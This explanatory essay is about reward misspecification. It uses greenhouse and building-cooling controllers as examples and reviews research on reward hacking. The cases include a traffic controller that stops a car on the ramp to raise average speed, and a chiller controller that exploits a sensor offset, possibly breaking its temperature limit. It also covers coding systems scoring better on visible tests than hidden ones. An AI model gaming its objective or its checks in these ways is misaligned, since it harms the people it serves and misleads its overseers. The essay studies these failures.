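1. A person values several features, and more of each is better.
2. Resources are limited, and more of any feature uses some of them up.
3. The objective rises with each feature it includes and ignores the rest.
4. Suppose the optimiser has finished while an omitted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature would free some resources, and spending them on an included feature would raise the score. The optimiser had therefore not finished.
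5. When it really has finished, every omitted feature must be at its minimum.

In an invented example, a dwarf tomato plant divides 100 units of light between its fruit and its stem. The buyer values the fruit at 12 cents times the square root of the units it gets, and a sturdy stem at 6 cents times the square root of the units it gets. Because of the square roots, each extra unit adds less value than the one before.

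| Light for fruit | Light for stem | Value of fruit (cents) | Value of sturdiness (cents) | Total (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 85 | 42 | 127 |
| 80 | 20 | 107 | 27 | 134 |
| 95 | 5 | 117 | 13 | 130 |
| 100 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

A controller rewarded only for fruit moves down the table. The buyer benefits at first, because the plant started with more stem than it needed. After the second row, the buyer loses value while the controller's score keeps rising. The last five units of light add 3 cents' worth of fruit but remove 13 cents' worth of sturdiness.

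The total ends only 7 cents below where it started because sturdiness cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, in which the person's total falls below any given level. This result requires that an omitted feature can get bad enough, and that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, as in the table, help meet the second condition. If a plant without a sturdy stem fell over and could not be sold, the loss would be its whole price.

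Economists have long studied a similar problem between employers and workers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares writing a reward for an AI system to designing incentives for someone whose work is only partly visible.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Real plants do not fit the second step perfectly. Stems and leaves support and feed the fruit, so a plant with too little of either produces a smaller harvest. A controller that optimizes only for fruit would stop well before the bottom row. In 2024, crowding weakened this protection because the plants leaned on one another.

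The theorem also assumes that more of an included feature always raises the score, whereas the 2024 price had a ceiling. The ceiling removed the reason to sacrifice a plant's stem for heavier fruit, but it also encouraged crowding, which had much the same effect on the stems.

Neglecting a feature is sometimes correct. If a farm sells tomatoes by weight, and a unit of light is always worth more when used to grow fruit than stem, the farm should use as little light as it can on stem growth.

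The theory explains the direction of the 2024 result but not most of the other faults in the competitions. A bad measurement stopped Trigger's irrigation and the late harvests came mainly from poor information about the fruit, and both faults lowered the score.

### Two remedies, and a problem with stems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding the omitted features constant while the optimiser works on the rest, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. A grower could approximate this by setting a minimum stem diameter, but only after realising that stems matter, and people often have not thought of the features they omit.

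The other remedy is to change the objective regularly. The person checks the current state, decides which features matter most now, and puts those in the objective for the next period. In the table, the grower would reward fruit until the plant reached the second row and then add sturdiness. This works if the optimiser doesn't waste resources or change things faster than people can react. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

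Plants grow slowly enough for a weekly review. In the model, an optimiser can move resources back to a neglected feature, but a grower cannot shorten a stem that has already stretched. The review would therefore have to catch the problem while the leaves were only starting to overlap.

### Do stronger optimisers exploit gaps more?

The theorem describes an optimiser that has finished its search, but real optimisers stop earlier. A more powerful controller should get closer to finishing its search, so it may do more damage with the same faulty objective.

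A search that compares more options is more likely to find one that scores well only because of an error, as with the overrated strategies in a simulator.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the idea in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine faulty rewards of three kinds, all of which have counterparts in a greenhouse:

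- The reward includes the right goals with the wrong weights, as when a penalty for damp air is too small.
- It replaces a goal with a different measure, as when fruit weight stands in for looks.
- It measures the right thing in too small an area, as when one thermometer represents several heating zones.

They then trained controllers of different sizes on each reward and scored them on the true goal. Five of the nine rewards led to worse results on the true goal, and in four of those five the behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

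In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the reward was for high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway went faster and average speed rose, but the stopped car never finished its trip.

Longer training made the true result worse in the Atari game, as did finer control of the car's acceleration in traffic. The reward and the true goal were usually still positively correlated, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have missed the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad controllers by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but on at least one task, every detector they tested did only slightly better than chance or worse than chance.

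The results depend partly on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true goal. In the insulin simulation it was the patient's expected cost, and the larger networks reduced medical risk but used more insulin. Many patients would prefer that trade-off. In addition, four of the nine faulty rewards did no harm, so a gap in an objective is not always dangerous.

More recent work supports the general mechanism and adds an exception. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how high reward accompanies real quality early in training, until strong optimisation produces unusual outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a mixture of true quality and an irrelevant feature, and gives an example in which training on a reward that looks accurate makes the results worse.

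The exception comes from *SpecBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that write large programs. The systems can see one set of tests, and researchers also score them on a hidden set. Nearly all did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest had one.

These findings are compatible. A coding system can read a description of what its user wants, and a stronger model is better at working out the intention behind it. The controllers in Pan and colleagues' simulations received only a number to maximise, as do most of the greenhouse controllers described here. A more skilled controller can raise the number further, but it still has no information about what the number leaves out. A greenhouse run by a language model that had read the grower's instructions might behave more like the coding systems.

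### Can greenhouses test the theory?

The competitions cannot show whether stronger controllers exploit gaps in their objectives more. A test would need controllers of different strengths with the same faulty objective, plus a separate measure of what the grower wanted. In 2024 the teams differed in their people, sensors and methods, and nobody scored the plants' appearance. The winning team's low mark for its AI approach in the qualifying round is slight evidence that finding the dense strategy did not require a powerful algorithm.

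Van Laatum and colleagues' combined controller was a stronger optimiser than either of its parts, and it earned more while breaking fewer climate limits. The theory would predict this, because the controller's objective included those limits. The simulator left out disease, so the result provides no information about it.

Researchers could run the missing test in a simulator, GreenLight-Gym, by training small and large networks on profit alone and then scoring them in a version that includes grey mould. If the larger networks lost more of their profit when mould was included, the result would fit the pattern Pan and colleagues found. The mould model would be rough, but it would be the same for every network.

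### Learning controllers in cooling systems

Cooling systems are a useful comparison because learning controllers have run real ones for months at a time. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane at a university campus and at a site with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

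The controller ran the chillers, which cool the water that cools the buildings. Its objective was to use as little energy as possible, and all other requirements were set as limits, 59 on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Every five minutes it evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings and discarded those likely to break a limit. From the rest, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a margin for uncertainty. If no combination was acceptable, the old rule-based controller took over.

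Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learning controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the other site. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) considers the two field experiments good evidence, but not a lasting rollout.

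Writing the limits was difficult. Facility managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation, but they could not list them all in advance. Some limits contradicted one another and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were tighter than necessary, which the team discovered when the old controller took actions that the new one was not allowed to take.

One episode comes closer to sensor exploitation than anything in the greenhouse competitions. At one point the chilled water had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), as measured by a master sensor in the shared pipe. Each chiller used its own sensor to reach its setpoint, and that sensor read 2 °F higher than the master. A chiller set to 45 °F therefore gave a master reading of 43 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45 °F without cooling the water more than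 the limit required.

Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it was if the chiller's sensor was wrong. But if the master sensor was wrong, the water was really at 47 °F and the controller was saving energy by breaking the limit. A graph of similar drift shows the readings jumping after the chillers' sensors were recalibrated, which makes it more likely that the chiller's sensor was wrong. The controller would have done the same thing either way, because it had learned how the two sensors were related and its limit referred to only one of them.

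### Newer systems in data centres

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a controller for 2,000 hours in a working Chinese data centre during 2024. The controller set the fans and cold-water valves of the units that blow cool air into two server rooms. It had learned from past records, without a simulator or experiments on the live system.

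Its reward subtracts four weighted terms: the cube of each fan's speed (because fan power rises with the cube), how far each valve is open, and penalties for warm air in the aisles and at the units. Each temperature penalty has the form

penalty = ln(1 + e^(temperature − threshold)).

The penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 at two degrees above. Because it starts to grow before the air is too warm, it rewards the controller for keeping a margin below the threshold. A penalty that started at the threshold would reward a margin only if the temperature were uncertain.

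Zhan and colleagues report that cooling energy per unit of server energy fell by 14% to 21%, with no limit broken. During one comparison, the aisles were slightly cooler than under the old controller. This fits the first step in the tomato table, where a system that starts out badly tuned can improve on several features at once.

The headline energy saving covers only the air units. The controller saved energy partly by slowing the fans and opening the cold-water valves a little wider, and the figure leaves out any extra energy used to supply the water. Zhan and colleagues describe that effect as marginal, and their reward does penalize open valves. Still, judging the controller by this figure alone would miss any energy use it moved to another part of the building.

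They also compared several methods on a small test system with 22 servers. Two rival learning methods used little energy but often let the air get too warm. Measuring the temperature would reveal this failure to balance two stated goals, so it was not a hidden gap.

According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a controller trained in a simulator has set the flow of air into the servers at one pilot region since 2021. Meta was extending the method to other existing data centres in 2024.

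| System | Objective | Main limits | Possible exploitation | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Least energy | 83 limits on actions and sensor readings | One ambiguous case | 9% and 13% of chiller plant energy |
| Zhan and colleagues | Low fan speed, small valve openings and cool air, weighted | Temperature thresholds | None reported | 14% to 21% of air-unit energy per unit of server energy |
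| Meta | Least energy and water | 18 to 30 °C and 13% to 80% humidity | None reported | 20% of fan energy and 4% of water |

The trials by Luo and colleagues are the most convincing because of the daily alternation. Zhan and colleagues compared some autumn runs with a May baseline, although they also ran the two controllers for two weeks each, one after the other. Meta's figures are the company's own. Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy in 2016, but *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the claim because it had not been peer reviewed or reproduced. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

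The lack of reported gaming is again weak evidence, since none of these trials set out to look for it. But designers also have fewer features to forget when they write the objective. Servers need air within a certain range of temperature and humidity, and sensors measure both. Equipment wear is easier to overlook, and Luo and colleagues protected against it by letting the chillers switch on or off at most once every two hours.

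### What is different about greenhouses?

The biggest difference between greenhouses and chiller plants is that greenhouse tests take much longer. In three months, Luo and colleagues could compare about 45 days under each controller at a chiller plant. With 70-day tomato crops and two compartments, 45 such comparisons would take more than eight years. Growers also cannot alternate controllers daily, because each one's effects on the crop last for weeks, whereas two hours were enough for them to fade in a chiller plant. Both problems make it much harder to tell gaming from bad luck.

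It also gives a controller fewer chances to discover a trick on real plants. That protection disappears if the controller has already learned the trick by training on thousands of simulated seasons.

The harm in a greenhouse often comes late and cannot be undone. If an office gets too warm, the old controller can usually correct it the same day, but a grower who finds stretched stems in the sixth week cannot reverse them. The delay makes gaming harder to stop, but permanent damage is easier to find afterwards. Growers can still inspect a stretched plant at harvest, while an uncomfortable afternoon in an office may leave no trace except in the sensor records.

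Staff can also weigh, cut open and taste a crop, so they can check the yield without relying on the controller's sensors. A building has a meter for electricity but nothing comparable for comfort. Luo and colleagues judged comfort by whether the controller kept within the managers' limits, which is the same information the controller used. Gaming should therefore be easier to find in a greenhouse than in an office, for features that people can see or measure at harvest.

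Market prices can expose gaps in an objective, but they can also make it look complete. When a shop rejects limp lettuce, the grower learns within days that the objective left something out, whereas office workers who are slightly too warm may never complain. "Use less energy" clearly omits much of what people want from a building, so Luo and colleagues spent a lot of time working out limits with the managers. Profit reflects only what buyers notice and pay for, but "maximise profit" sounds as if it already covers everything that matters to the grower. The 2024 competition used a price formula instead of real buyers.
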